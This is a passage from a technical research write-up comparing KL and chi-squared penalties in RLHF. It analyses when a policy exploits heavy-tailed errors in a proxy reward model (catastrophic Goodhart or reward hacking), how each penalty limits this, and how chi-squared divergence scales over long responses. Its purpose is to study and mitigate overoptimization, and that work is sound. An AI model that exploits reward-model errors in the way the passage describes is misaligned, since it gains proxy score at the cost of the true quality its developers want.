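The true gain is highest near β = 0.2, and below that the policy overoptimizes. For small β the true gain is approximately 2√(2β), so dividing β by 100 cuts it by a factor of ten. Under the chi-squared penalty, catastrophic Goodhart therefore occurs only in the limit β → 0. With the same error, the KL-penalized objective has no maximum at any β.

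The result doesn't depend on V being normal. For any reward U, max(0, U − c) is the integral over t ≥ c of the indicator that U > t. The chi-squared policy is therefore a mixture of threshold policies, each of which samples from the base policy's outputs with U > t for some t ≥ c. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward of a threshold policy returns to the base level as t grows, provided that V and X are independent, X has a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, and V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. As β goes to zero, c and therefore every threshold in the mixture go to infinity, so the chi-squared policy's gain in true reward goes to zero.

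This happens because a power tail is nearly flat over short distances. With α = 3 and a threshold of 100, an output with V = 1 needs an error above 99, and an output with V = −1 needs one above 101. The first error is only 6% more likely than the second, so clearing the threshold is almost no evidence about V. With a standard normal error, the first would be about 10⁸⁷ times as likely, and selection on U would strongly favor good outputs.

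The true gain also depends on the mean excess for other error distributions. For a lognormal error, the mean excess grows without limit, though a little more slowly than c, so the true gain again vanishes. For an exponential error with rate 1, both the mean excess and the true gain converge to 1. For a Gaussian error, the mean excess shrinks to zero and the true gain grows without bound. A finite variance is enough for the penalty to control proxy reward, but the true gain survives strong optimization only if the error has a much lighter tail than finite variance requires.

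Kwa and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in a simulation of best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They drew V and X independently, usually giving V twice the standard deviation of X, and raised n from 1 to 65,536. With a normal error, V rose throughout. With lognormal errors or Student t errors with three or five degrees of freedom, all of which have finite variance, V rose and then fell. The decline began at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of the six combinations of V and X that used these errors. With a Lévy error, whose tail is heavy enough to make its mean infinite, V never rose significantly above zero.

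### Choosing β

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a weak penalty can let a policy exploit errors in the proxy, while under a strong penalty the policy reaches near-optimal true reward only if the base policy or the proxy is good. In the Pareto example, a penalty that is too strong (β = 10) or too weak (β = 0.0001) loses at least 90% of the gain in true reward available at β = 0.2.

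In this model, a developer can find the best β without measuring true reward, because the true gain is 1/m(c) and the mean excess m(c) depends only on proxy rewards under the base policy. The developer could score a large sample of base outputs, compute the average excess above each possible cutoff c, and pick the cutoff where that average is smallest. The matching β is the sample average of max(0, U − c). In the example, 22% of base outputs score above the best cutoff, so a few thousand samples would be enough to estimate that cutoff accurately.

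The shortcut relies on V being normal and independent of the error. If the outputs with the largest errors are also worse than average, the true gain can peak at a larger β and then become negative. The developer cannot detect this from proxy scores alone and needs to measure true reward directly at several values of β. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces independence with a known correlation between proxy and true reward. Its guarantee is stated in standard deviations, so it also requires finite variances.

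### When the variance is infinite

For α between 1 and 2, the chi-squared formula still produces a policy. Finding the cutoff only requires E₀[max(0, U − c)] to be finite, which a finite mean ensures. For example, with α = 1.5 and β = 10, the cutoff is −7 and the true gain is 0.1, the same gain as for α = 3 at that β.

What fails is the argument that this policy is the best one. Its density ratio grows in proportion to U, so its average proxy reward involves the base policy's average of U², which is infinite. Its chi-squared divergence is infinite for the same reason, and the objective becomes infinity minus infinity. Combining reward and penalty output by output before averaging doesn't help. If w grows like kU for large U, each output contributes about

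(k − βk²/2) U²

to the objective. This is positive for every k between 0 and 2/β, so all of these policies have an infinite objective. The formula's k = 1/β gives the largest contribution from each output, but the total is infinite either way.

An optimizer therefore need not converge to the formula's policy. It can also raise the objective without limit using policies with finite proxy reward and a tiny divergence, such as the clipped ones above, whose true gain is close to zero. A developer who computed the formula's policy directly and sampled from it would get the modest true gain of 0.1, but one who trained on the penalized objective might not.

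### A logarithm brings the problem back

Zhang and colleagues study heavy-tailed rewards using the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1. At order 2, the Rényi divergence equals log(1 + χ²), so a budget on it is equivalent to a budget on chi-squared. Their optimal policy has the same form, with a density ratio proportional to max(0, U − c). Their proof assumes the finite-variance condition, that U² has a finite average under the base policy. They also prove that a fixed Rényi budget of any order above 1 limits the proxy gain when the tail falls like exp(−x^θ), even for θ below 1.

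Their experiments use a penalty with a fixed β instead of a budget, which makes the logarithm important. Suppose a policy samples only base outputs with reward above t. Its density ratio is 1/P₀(U > t) on those outputs and zero elsewhere, so its Rényi divergence is −log P₀(U > t) at every order. For a heavy-tailed reward, this divergence grows more slowly than t. The proxy gain therefore eventually exceeds any multiple of the penalty, so the objective has no maximum. With a Pareto reward, α = 3 and t = 10,000, the policy gains about 15,000 in proxy reward with a Rényi divergence of about 28. At β = 1, the chi-squared penalty for the same policy would be 5 × 10¹¹.

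Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and evaluated it with a larger one, whose scores they call the gold reward. To make the training reward heavy-tailed, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of outputs. If the original scores have a Gaussian-like tail, the eighth power has a tail like exp(−x^(1/4)), which is heavy but has finite variance. They set β = 1 and ran up to 1,500 training steps at each order from 1 to 10.

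Under KL, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. At orders 2 and above, the gold reward rose and then leveled off. The pattern was the same when the heavy tail came from added random noise instead.

The results favor the higher orders, but a safe optimum can't explain them, because the objective has no optimum at any order when the reward is unbounded in this way. One possible explanation is that training hadn't gone far enough to reach the extreme outputs. For a given policy, the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order increases, so at equal β the higher-order runs penalized that policy at least as much as the KL run did. Runs matched for proxy reward, or continued until the proxy stopped rising, would show whether the higher orders did better because of the penalty's shape or because of its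 strength.

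## Gaussian reward error and the true gain given up

A chi-squared penalty protects against rare, large errors in the proxy reward, but it gives up some of the true gain when errors are mild. Gaussian error that is independent of true quality is a fair test of this loss, because a KL penalty is safe under such error. Chi-squared gives up at most about a tenth of the true gain if the policies trained with the two penalties may move equally far from the reference policy in KL divergence, but it can give up nearly all of it if both penalties use the same β.

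### Proxy and true reward rise together

Let V and X be independent Gaussians with mean zero under the base policy, and let σ be the standard deviation of U = V + X. A high U is partly quality and partly luck, and for Gaussians the split is the same at every level:

E₀[V | U = u] = s·u, with s = Var(V)/Var(U).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it holds approximately when the error is small and bounded instead of Gaussian. The paper calls the resulting shortfall *regressional Goodhart*. The fraction s is the share of the proxy reward that is true reward, which is one half if V and X have equal variance.

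Under any f-divergence penalty, the optimal policy's density ratio depends on the output only through the proxy reward U. The true gain is therefore s times the proxy gain. Overoptimization cannot happen in this model, so the penalties differ only in how much proxy reward the policy gains.

### How fast each gain grows

Exponential tilting multiplies the Gaussian density of U by exp(U/β). Completing the square shows that the result is the same bell curve, moved to the right by σ²/β. So under KL

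proxy gain = σ²/β and KL divergence = σ²/(2β²).

Under chi-squared, write the cutoff as c = aσ and let Z be a standard Gaussian. The density ratio is (σ/β) max(0, Z − a), and since it must average to 1, β = σ E[max(0, Z − a)]. Integration by parts, as in the Pareto example, turns E[Z max(0, Z − a)] into P(Z > a), which gives

proxy gain = σ P(Z > a) / E[max(0, Z − a)].

Substituting β for the denominator gives (σ²/β) P(Z > a). At the same β, the chi-squared gain is therefore the KL gain multiplied by the share of base outputs that the chi-squared policy keeps. With a = 2, the policy keeps only the top 2.3% of outputs, so its gain is 2.3% of the KL gain.

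When the cutoff a is large, E[max(0, Z − a)] is roughly exp(−a²/2) times a power of a. So a is about √(2 log(σ/β)), and the chi-squared gain is slightly more than aσ. Dividing β by ten multiplies the KL gain by ten but adds less than σ to the chi-squared gain.

| β (in units of σ) | KL gain (in units of σ) | Chi-squared gain (in units of σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.83 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.63 |
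| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.29 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 3.86 |

### Three ways to match the policies

The gap in that table is mostly due to a difference in how far the two policies have moved from the base policy. The chi-squared policy with a = 2 has a β of 0.0085σ, a KL divergence from the base policy of 4.16 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 79, and a proxy gain of 2.68σ. A KL policy with the same β gains 118σ, but its KL divergence is 6,900 nats. The table below compares the chi-squared policy with three KL policies, each matched to it on one measure, and does the same for a weaker and a stronger cutoff. All gains are in units of σ.

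| Cutoff a | Chi-squared gain | KL gain at the same β | KL gain at the same KL divergence | KL gain at the same chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.40 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 118 | 2.88 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 4.43 | 140,000 | 4.64 | 3.32 |

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the highest average proxy reward of any policy with no more KL divergence. If another such policy had a higher average proxy reward, its penalized objective would also be higher, which contradicts the first policy being optimal. The same argument works for chi-squared. The argument doesn't depend on the error being Gaussian, but in the Gaussian case here, more proxy reward always means more true reward as well.

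Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that if the reward's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, no policy can gain more than σ√(2 KL). The tilted policy reaches this bound exactly, since its gain is σ²/β and its KL is σ²/(2β²). Mroueh stresses that a better algorithm cannot exceed the bound, because at a given KL the bound depends only on the distribution of rewards under the base policy.

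At equal KL divergence, the chi-squared policy gives up 10% of the gain at a = 0, 7% at a = 2 and 4.5% at a = 4. The loss peaks at a little over 10%, for cutoffs slightly below the average reward, and shrinks under both very weak and very strong optimization. At equal chi-squared divergence, the KL policy falls short by 15%, 22% and 25% at the same values of a, and the shortfall keeps growing towards a limit of 29%. A developer who caps the KL divergence therefore gives up rather little by choosing the chi-squared shape, even when the reward contains nothing to protect against.

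KL is a reasonable choice for measuring how much the policy's outputs have changed overall. Chi-squared comes closer to measuring how much more common the policy makes any rare output, whose reward nobody has checked. Setting β equal for both penalties doesn't correspond to matching either kind of change, which matters for any experiment that compares them this way.

### Why a gain of 118 standard deviations is not on offer

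The column for equal β also relies on the Gaussian model far outside the range where it could hold. The base policy would produce an output 118 standard deviations above average less than once in 10³⁰⁰⁰ samples, and no reward model has been trained on such outputs.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a number on that limit. In their model every response has an independent Gaussian true reward, and the developer learns about these rewards only from M comparisons between pairs of responses. With a KL budget of K nats, the true gain is at most

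σ_V √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ_V is the standard deviation of V and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first part of the minimum is the same kind of ceiling as Mroueh's. The second part comes from the data. A response that never appeared in a comparison is, as far as anyone knows, average, so the best a policy can do is pick the best of the responses that did appear, and there are at most 2M of them.

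With 300,000 comparisons and the most generous assumption, p = 1, the logarithm is 13.3, so the bound stops rising at 13.3 nats, where the true gain is at most 5.2 standard deviations. Within that range, the true gain of the chi-squared policies in the table is not much lower.

Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula's shape. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. Their formula fitted the resulting gains with an R² of 97% to 99%, which suggests that the Gaussian model describes optimization at moderate strength reasonably well.

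When the reward's tail is light, extreme outputs add little to the average reward, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. They searched for token sequences that the Starling reward model scores highly. The base policy gave the highest-scoring sequence they found a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied the base policy would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. For a Gaussian reward, tilting the base policy by the same 13.35 nats would raise the average by about five standard deviations.

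### Weak optimization

When β is large, the choice of penalty hardly matters. Once β is large enough that the chi-squared policy deletes nothing, its density ratio is exactly 1 + (U − μ)/β, where μ is the average reward. The true gain is the base policy's average of V(w − 1), so

true gain = Cov(U, V)/β and proxy gain = Var(U)/β.

These two formulas hold even if the rewards aren't Gaussian and the errors aren't independent. The fraction of the proxy gain that is true gain is Cov(U, V)/Var(U), the slope of the regression line of V on U. With independent error, Cov(U, V) equals Var(V), so the fraction is Var(V)/Var(U). A Gaussian reward has no lowest value, so the policy always gives some outputs zero probability. At β = 3σ, this happens to only about 0.1% of outputs, and the formulas are off by about 0.1%.

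The corresponding statement for KL is an identity from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Under exponential tilting, the average of any quantity g changes by exactly

Cov₀(g, exp(U/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken under the base policy. For large β, exp(U/β) is close to 1 + U/β and Z is close to 1. With g = V, this gives Cov(U, V)/β, the same as for chi-squared.

Differences appear at the next order. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, expand the true gain of the tilted policy in its KL divergence d and get A√d + Bd. Write Z for the proxy reward rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and take V to have mean 0. Then

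A = √2 E₀[VZ] and B = E₀[VZ²] − (2/3) E₀[VZ] E₀[Z³].

The same expansion for the chi-squared policy gives the same A, but B = (1/3) E₀[VZ] E₀[Z³]. The difference between the two values of B simplifies to E₀[eZ²], where e is an output's true reward minus the value predicted by the regression line of V on U. For the same divergence, the KL policy gains more true reward if outputs with extreme proxy rewards tend to be better than the line predicts, and the chi-squared policy gains more if they tend to be worse. In the independent Gaussian case, e averages to zero at every level of U, so KL's advantage appears only at third order.

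Choosing a chi-squared penalty over a KL penalty has little effect on the true gain. Suppose the proxy reward U is standard Gaussian and the average true reward at a given U is 0.5U − 0.1(U² − 1), which falls when U is high. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the KL policy gains 0.069 in true reward and the chi-squared policy gains 0.070.

Choi and colleagues tested their formula on summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest for divergences up to 0.1 nats. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone. Actual training was less efficient than the ideal tilt, and in a small experiment with DPO, the gain was about half of what tilting would give at the same divergence.

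### Independent error under exponential tilting

In the Gaussian case, the KL policy's true gain is s times σ²/β, which equals Var(V)/β. This does not depend on the variance of the error, so a noisier reward model leads to the same improvement in V at the same β.

The rare-error example also relied on the fact that exponential weights split into a factor for V and a factor for X. When V and X are independent, the normalizing constant splits too. Under the tilted policy, V and X therefore remain independent, and each has the distribution it would have if it were the whole reward. The argument requires only that exp(V/β) and exp(X/β) have finite averages, which excludes heavy-tailed errors.

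No other f-divergence penalty has this property for every independent error, because only exponential functions turn sums into products. Under chi-squared, whether an output clears the cutoff depends on V and X together. More noise raises the cutoff, and a good output with a sufficiently negative error falls below it and gets zero probability.

Reward error can still reduce the true gain under KL. The KL divergence is the sum of a part from changing the distribution of V and a part from changing that of X, and for Gaussians only the fraction s comes from V. If a developer adjusts β until the divergence hits a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did for some tasks, a noisier reward leads to a larger β and a smaller true gain. The table sets the standard deviation of V to 1 and varies the noise.

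| Standard deviation of X | True gain, KL at β = 0.1 | KL divergence of that policy (nats) | True gain, chi-squared at β = 0.1 | True gain, KL held at 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 10 | 500 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

When the divergence is held at 2 nats, noise reduces the KL policy's true gain by about as much as it reduces the chi-squared policy's at fixed β. At fixed β, the KL policy loses no true gain to noise, but only because it moves further from the base policy.

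### Correlated errors

Suppose the error is related to true quality. Averaging exp((V + X)/β) over the error at a given level of true reward v gives exp(v/β) M(v), where M(v) is the base policy's average of exp(X/β) among outputs with V = v. The tilted policy therefore treats V as if the reward were

V + β log M(V).

If the error is independent of quality v, M is constant and cancels. Otherwise, M acts as a bonus for certain levels of quality. If the error at level v is Gaussian, the bonus is the error's mean plus its variance divided by 2β. So even when the error averages zero at every v, the policy shifts towards the levels where the reward model's error varies most, and this effect grows as β falls.

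In the earlier counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, only outputs with V between −1 and 1 have any error. That error has a variance of 4, which gives outputs in this range a bonus of 2/β. At β = 0.5, 99.8% of the policy's outputs fall in this range, and the true gain is only 0.49, compared with 2 if the error were independent of V. The weak-optimization formula does not predict this shortfall. The covariance between X and V is zero, so the predicted gain is 1/β, as for independent error.

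Jointly Gaussian V and X with a nonzero covariance are easier to handle, since the average of V is still a fixed multiple of U. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the true share for this case:

s = (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X)).

They assume that V varies more than X, which keeps s positive. Without that assumption, s is negative when Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V), which means the reward model underrates good outputs so much that better ones get lower scores. If Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and Cov(V, X) = −1.5, then s = −0.25, and each unit of proxy reward gained lowers true reward by a quarter of a unit, from the first step of training and under any penalty. The earlier comparisons still hold, except that the policy that gained more true reward now loses more. At a = 2, the chi-squared policy loses 0.95 in true reward, while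 the KL policy loses 1.02 at the same KL divergence and 42 at the same β.

Majka and El-Mhamdi model optimization as keeping only outputs with a proxy reward above a rising threshold. In the Gaussian case, they show that the correlation between proxy and true reward among the remaining outputs falls to zero, even while their average true reward keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. So even when the proxy no longer ranks the trained policy's outputs correctly, training may still be helping.

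Real reward models do not fully fit the independent Gaussian model. Gao and colleagues, who also used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, saw the gold score rise and then fall as they optimized a proxy. Independent Gaussian error cannot produce this fall. They mainly suspect features that indicate quality only up to a point, such as answer length. A proxy that has learned to prefer longer answers will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise attribute the fall to dependence between error and quality, since the reward models they measured appeared to have light tails. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have heavier-tailed errors than the open ones they measured.

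## Long outputs and the growth of chi-squared divergence

The examples so far treat an output as a single choice, but a language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Small changes to each token's probability add up in the KL divergence of the whole response but multiply in its chi-squared divergence. Unless β is extremely small, a chi-squared penalty on whole responses therefore keeps the policy within a few nats of the base policy, however long the responses are.

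### From tokens to whole responses

Suppose a response has T tokens. Let r_t be the probability of token t under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The density ratio of the response is the product

w = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T.

The KL divergence is the new policy's average of log w. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the token-level KL divergences add. The chi-squared divergence depends on w itself, through 1 + χ² = E₀[w²]. If the tokens are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and

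1 + χ² = (1 + χ₁²)(1 + χ₂²) … (1 + χ_T²),

where χ_t² is the chi-squared divergence of token t alone. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, prove the same formula for the variance of w, which equals the chi-squared divergence because w averages 1.

For a small change, a token's KL divergence is about half its chi-squared divergence. The table assumes a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 at every token.

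| Tokens | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 21,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1.6 × 10⁴³ |

Best-of-n sampling avoids this growth because its divergence depends on n, not on length. The Rényi divergence of order 2, log(1 + χ²), is also additive over independent tokens, but penalizing it fails under heavy-tailed rewards, as shown in the previous sections.

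### When tokens depend on earlier ones

In a real model, the change at token t depends on the text so far, the prefix h. Write χ_t²(h) for the chi-squared divergence of the next token after h. Averaging w² over the last token, with its prefix fixed, produces a factor of 1 + χ_T²(h). Repeating this for each earlier token shows that if χ_t²(h) lies between a and b at every prefix, then

(1 + a)^T ≤ 1 + χ² ≤ (1 + b)^T.

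If the chi-squared divergence between the next-token distributions is at least 0.01 at every prefix, the divergence between the distributions over full 1,000-token outputs is at least about 21,000, regardless of how the tokens depend on one another.

When the divergence varies between prefixes, 1 + χ² is still a product, but each factor uses an average of χ_t²(h) weighted in proportion to π₀(h)w(h)². *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) sets out the chain rule for KL, which averages over prefixes from the new policy, with weights π₀(h)w(h). Chi-squared therefore gives more weight than KL does to prefixes that the new policy has made more common.

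Suppose the base policy opens 1% of responses with a certain word and the new policy opens 10% with it. The second token's chi-squared divergence is 100 after that word and zero after any other. The first token's divergence is 0.82, and the second token's averages 1 over the base policy's prefixes. The total divergence is about 101, much more than the 2.6 obtained by multiplying (1 + 0.82) by (1 + 1) and subtracting 1. The product is too low because the second token's distribution changes only after that word, which the new policy uses ten times as often.

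### A limit on whole responses

When proxy rewards span a range R, the chi-squared optimum's density ratio w is at most 1 + R/β, regardless of response length. With R/β = 1,000, w is at most 1,001. The KL divergence from the base policy is the average of log w under the optimized policy, so it is at most log 1,001 ≈ 6.9 nats, whether responses have 10 tokens or 10,000. At 1,000 tokens, that is an average of at most 0.007 nats per token.

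The limit under a KL penalty doesn't depend on length either, but it is R/β nats, which is 1,000 in this example. To allow L nats, a developer needs a β of about R/L under KL and about R·exp(−L) under chi-squared.

Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets of 6 and 10 nats for story continuations, one below and one above 6.9. An experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning for reasoning can involve much larger changes. They compared a four-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They generated text from the base model, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy from training.

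These figures give a lower bound on how far the combined system is from the base model. Its responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so about 250 tokens per response were insertions. At each insertion, the base model gives another token a higher probability, so the inserted token's probability is at most one half. Each insertion therefore adds at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, for a total of at least 170 nats per response. A chi-squared optimum would move that far only if R/β were about 10⁷⁵. The trained model's own divergence could be smaller or larger.

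Estimates based on a typical token give a much smaller divergence. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) compares several base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and reports median Jensen–Shannon divergences per token between 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. For small changes, KL is about four times the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If every token changed by the median amount, the total KL over a 6,000-token response would be between 0.3 and 9 nats.

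But the total depends on the mean, which a few tokens can dominate. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, finds that one training method leaves the distribution nearly unchanged at more than 83% of positions, and another at more than 98%. Large changes occur at a small share of the remaining positions.

### Does the base policy have to be capable already?

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post about optimizing for a flawed measurement, expects a chi-squared penalty to be useful mainly when the base policy is already capable. If no outcome can become exponentially more likely than under the base policy, training can't teach the policy to do something the base policy almost never does.

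A simple case shows how capable the base policy has to be. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the base policy's success rate on a given problem. If β is at most p, the chi-squared optimum gives every wrong answer zero probability and multiplies the probability of every correct one by 1/p. If β is larger than p, the success rate rises to p(1 + (1 − p)/β). The table compares a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.001 to a KL penalty with β = 0.145. Both limit the increase to a factor of about 1,000.

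| Base success rate | Chi-squared optimum | KL optimum with a similar limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% |
| 1% | 100% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The base policy only needs to succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, whatever the length of the solution. In the reasoning experiment, the base model solved 10% of the competition problems on a single attempt, and the trained model solved 19%. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved 30% at least once. Making a model always solve a problem that it now solves once in 16 attempts requires only 2.8 nats, so much of the gain from this kind of training could in principle fit within the limit.

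This is the best reply to the objection, but it doesn't show that training can find such a policy. A network has to recognize which partial solutions will succeed if it is to produce only correct answers while otherwise writing like the base model. Learning a new way of working may be easier. With the trained model's tokens inserted, every response began with "Alright", and responses averaged nearly twice the base model's length. A chi-squared penalty with R/β = 1,000 would prevent a change of that size even if the change improved the answers.

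*Sparse but Critical* also finds that training mostly moves probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. The resulting responses may still have been rare, since a sequence of 250 particular choices, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁵.

The objection is strongest for tasks with many steps. If a task has 20 steps and the base policy gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. The chi-squared optimum at β = 0.001 completes it only once in 1,000 attempts, even though doubling the probability of the right choice at each step would make it succeed every time.

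A developer can get around the limit by training in rounds, using each trained policy as the base policy for the next round. On the 20-step task, the success rate would rise from one in a million to about one in 1,000 after the first round and to nearly 100% after the second. But a faulty output that gets the top reward would become more common just as quickly, so the developer would need to check the true reward between rounds.

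### Estimating the ratio for a long response

Training algorithms estimate a divergence from sampled responses. In the 1,000-token example, log w averages 5 over the new policy's responses, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so 100 responses are enough to estimate the KL divergence to within about 0.3 nats.

Chi-squared is much harder to estimate because it requires the average of w. That average is about 21,000, but half of the responses have a w below about 150. Roughly one response in 1,000 accounts for half of the average, and an estimate accurate to 10% takes about two million responses. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 21,000 samples from the base policy are worth about as much as one from the new policy.

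The same difficulty arises in importance sampling, which reweights responses that a slightly different policy generated. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, explain that the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can give different token probabilities even with identical parameters. Over a long response, these small differences can make the ratios vary by several orders of magnitude, and a few responses then dominate the estimate. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem with the product of only a few consecutive token ratios, which it replaces with the exponential of a weighted sum of log ratios.

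Zhang, Ye and colleagues use only the ratios up to token t for the update at that token, which reduces the variance without adding bias. If each token has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the full ratio over 1,000 tokens has about 12,000 times the variance of the ratio over the first 100. They also clip the ratio, with limits on its logarithm that widen in proportion to √t, because the logarithm's standard deviation grows at about that rate. On mathematics problems with responses of up to 8,000 tokens, their method had the best average score of the methods they compared.

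Importance sampling usually compares two versions of a policy only a few updates apart, whereas a penalty compares the current policy with the original base policy, which can be much further away. In 32-bit arithmetic, w overflows once log w exceeds 88.7, about half of the 170 nats in the reasoning experiment. Storing log w avoids the overflow, but the chi-squared penalty is still proportional to w, so a single response can dominate an update.

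A common remedy is to clip w at a maximum M, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues clip a function of the density ratios in their training loss. The clipped penalty grows only linearly beyond M, so if M is too low, a policy can gain by exploiting a large enough error, however rare it is. When rewards span a known range R, setting M to at least 2(1 + R/β) leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If R/β = 1,000, this minimum is about 2,000. The optimal policy's w never exceeds 1,001 in that case, so overflow mainly affects policies that have already drifted too far.

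### Penalizing tokens instead

A developer can avoid estimating w by computing a divergence at each token and adding the results. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) does this with Bregman divergences, another family that includes KL, citing tractability. In the 1,000-token example, a token-level chi-squared penalty would be proportional to 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, instead of 21,000.

The sum of the per-token divergences equals the divergence of the whole response for KL, but not for chi-squared. Penalizing the chi-squared sum is therefore a different objective, and it loses the protection against heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier case with a tail index of 3, each additional "the" halves a response's base probability and multiplies its error by 1.26. After 60 repetitions, the error is about one million and the base probability is about 10⁻¹⁸.

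A policy could copy the base policy until a response happens to contain 20 repetitions, which occurs about once in a million responses, and then always continue to 60. This would raise its average proxy reward by about 1. At each of the 40 forced tokens, the policy raises a probability of one half to 1, which gives a token-level chi-squared divergence of 1. But it reaches those tokens only about once in a million responses, so the expected sum is about 0.00004. The KL divergence is about 0.00003, but the chi-squared divergence of the whole response is about one million.

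With more repetitions, the policy can keep the same gain in proxy reward while the token-level penalty shrinks towards zero, so catastrophic Goodhart returns. Because each token's probability only doubles, chi-squared is at most 2.6 times KL. But a token-level chi-squared penalty increases sharply when the policy raises the probability of a very unlikely token. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, and treats the change as negligible because it moves so little probability. The chi-squared divergence for this change is about 0.1, compared with 0.004 for KL.

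In a related result for tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the possible penalties on the choice at each step can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy eventually led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

Token-level ratios in importance sampling also change the objective. Han and Hu show that these ratios correct the probability of the next token but leave the prefixes as the old policy generated them. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) accepts this error in exchange for lower variance, and proves a bound on the error that grows with the total change over the response. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) objects that two responses with the same opening get identical ratios on the shared tokens, even if one response ends well and the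 other badly.

GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response but takes its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. Zhang, Ye and colleagues point out that the result is no longer an exact correction. The root also makes large changes look small. For example, a difference of 170 nats over 6,217 tokens becomes a ratio of 1.03.

The altered reward in *EMA Policy Gradient* lets a developer aim for the optimum of the whole-response chi-squared penalty without computing w, because it is used with an ordinary KL penalty, which is a sum over tokens. The developer first has to estimate λ for each prompt by scoring a sample of base responses, which can be of any length. Responses to which the chi-squared optimum gives zero probability have no finite altered reward, so the developer also has to choose a minimum value for them.

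## Chi-squared preference optimization

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's KL penalty by changing one function in the DPO training loss. Huang, Zhan and colleagues proved that, with enough human comparisons, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that favors outputs the base policy already produces fairly often. The proof covers errors from having too few comparisons, but not heavy-tailed errors or biased labels. In their experiment, χPO did much better than DPO when the penalty weight β was too small or training ran too long, and about as well when both methods used their best settings.

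### From DPO to χPO

DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Each one consists of a prompt, a response y⁺ that a labeler preferred, and a response y⁻ that the labeler rejected. DPO looks for the policy that maximizes the sum, over all comparisons, of

log σ(β log w(y⁺) − β log w(y⁻)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

As before, β log w is the reward that the policy implies for a response, up to a constant, and σ converts a difference in reward into the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeler prefers y⁺.

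χPO replaces log w with

φ(w) = w + log w.

This φ is the derivative of f(w) = (w − 1)²/2 + w log w, so the penalty behind χPO is β/2 times the chi-squared divergence plus β times the KL divergence. The KL term keeps every probability positive, which is necessary for a DPO-style loss to recover rewards from the policy. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for w + γ log w with any γ in (0, 1], so the weight of the KL term hardly matters in theory.

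Under this mixed penalty, the best policy satisfies

w + log w = (U − c)/β,

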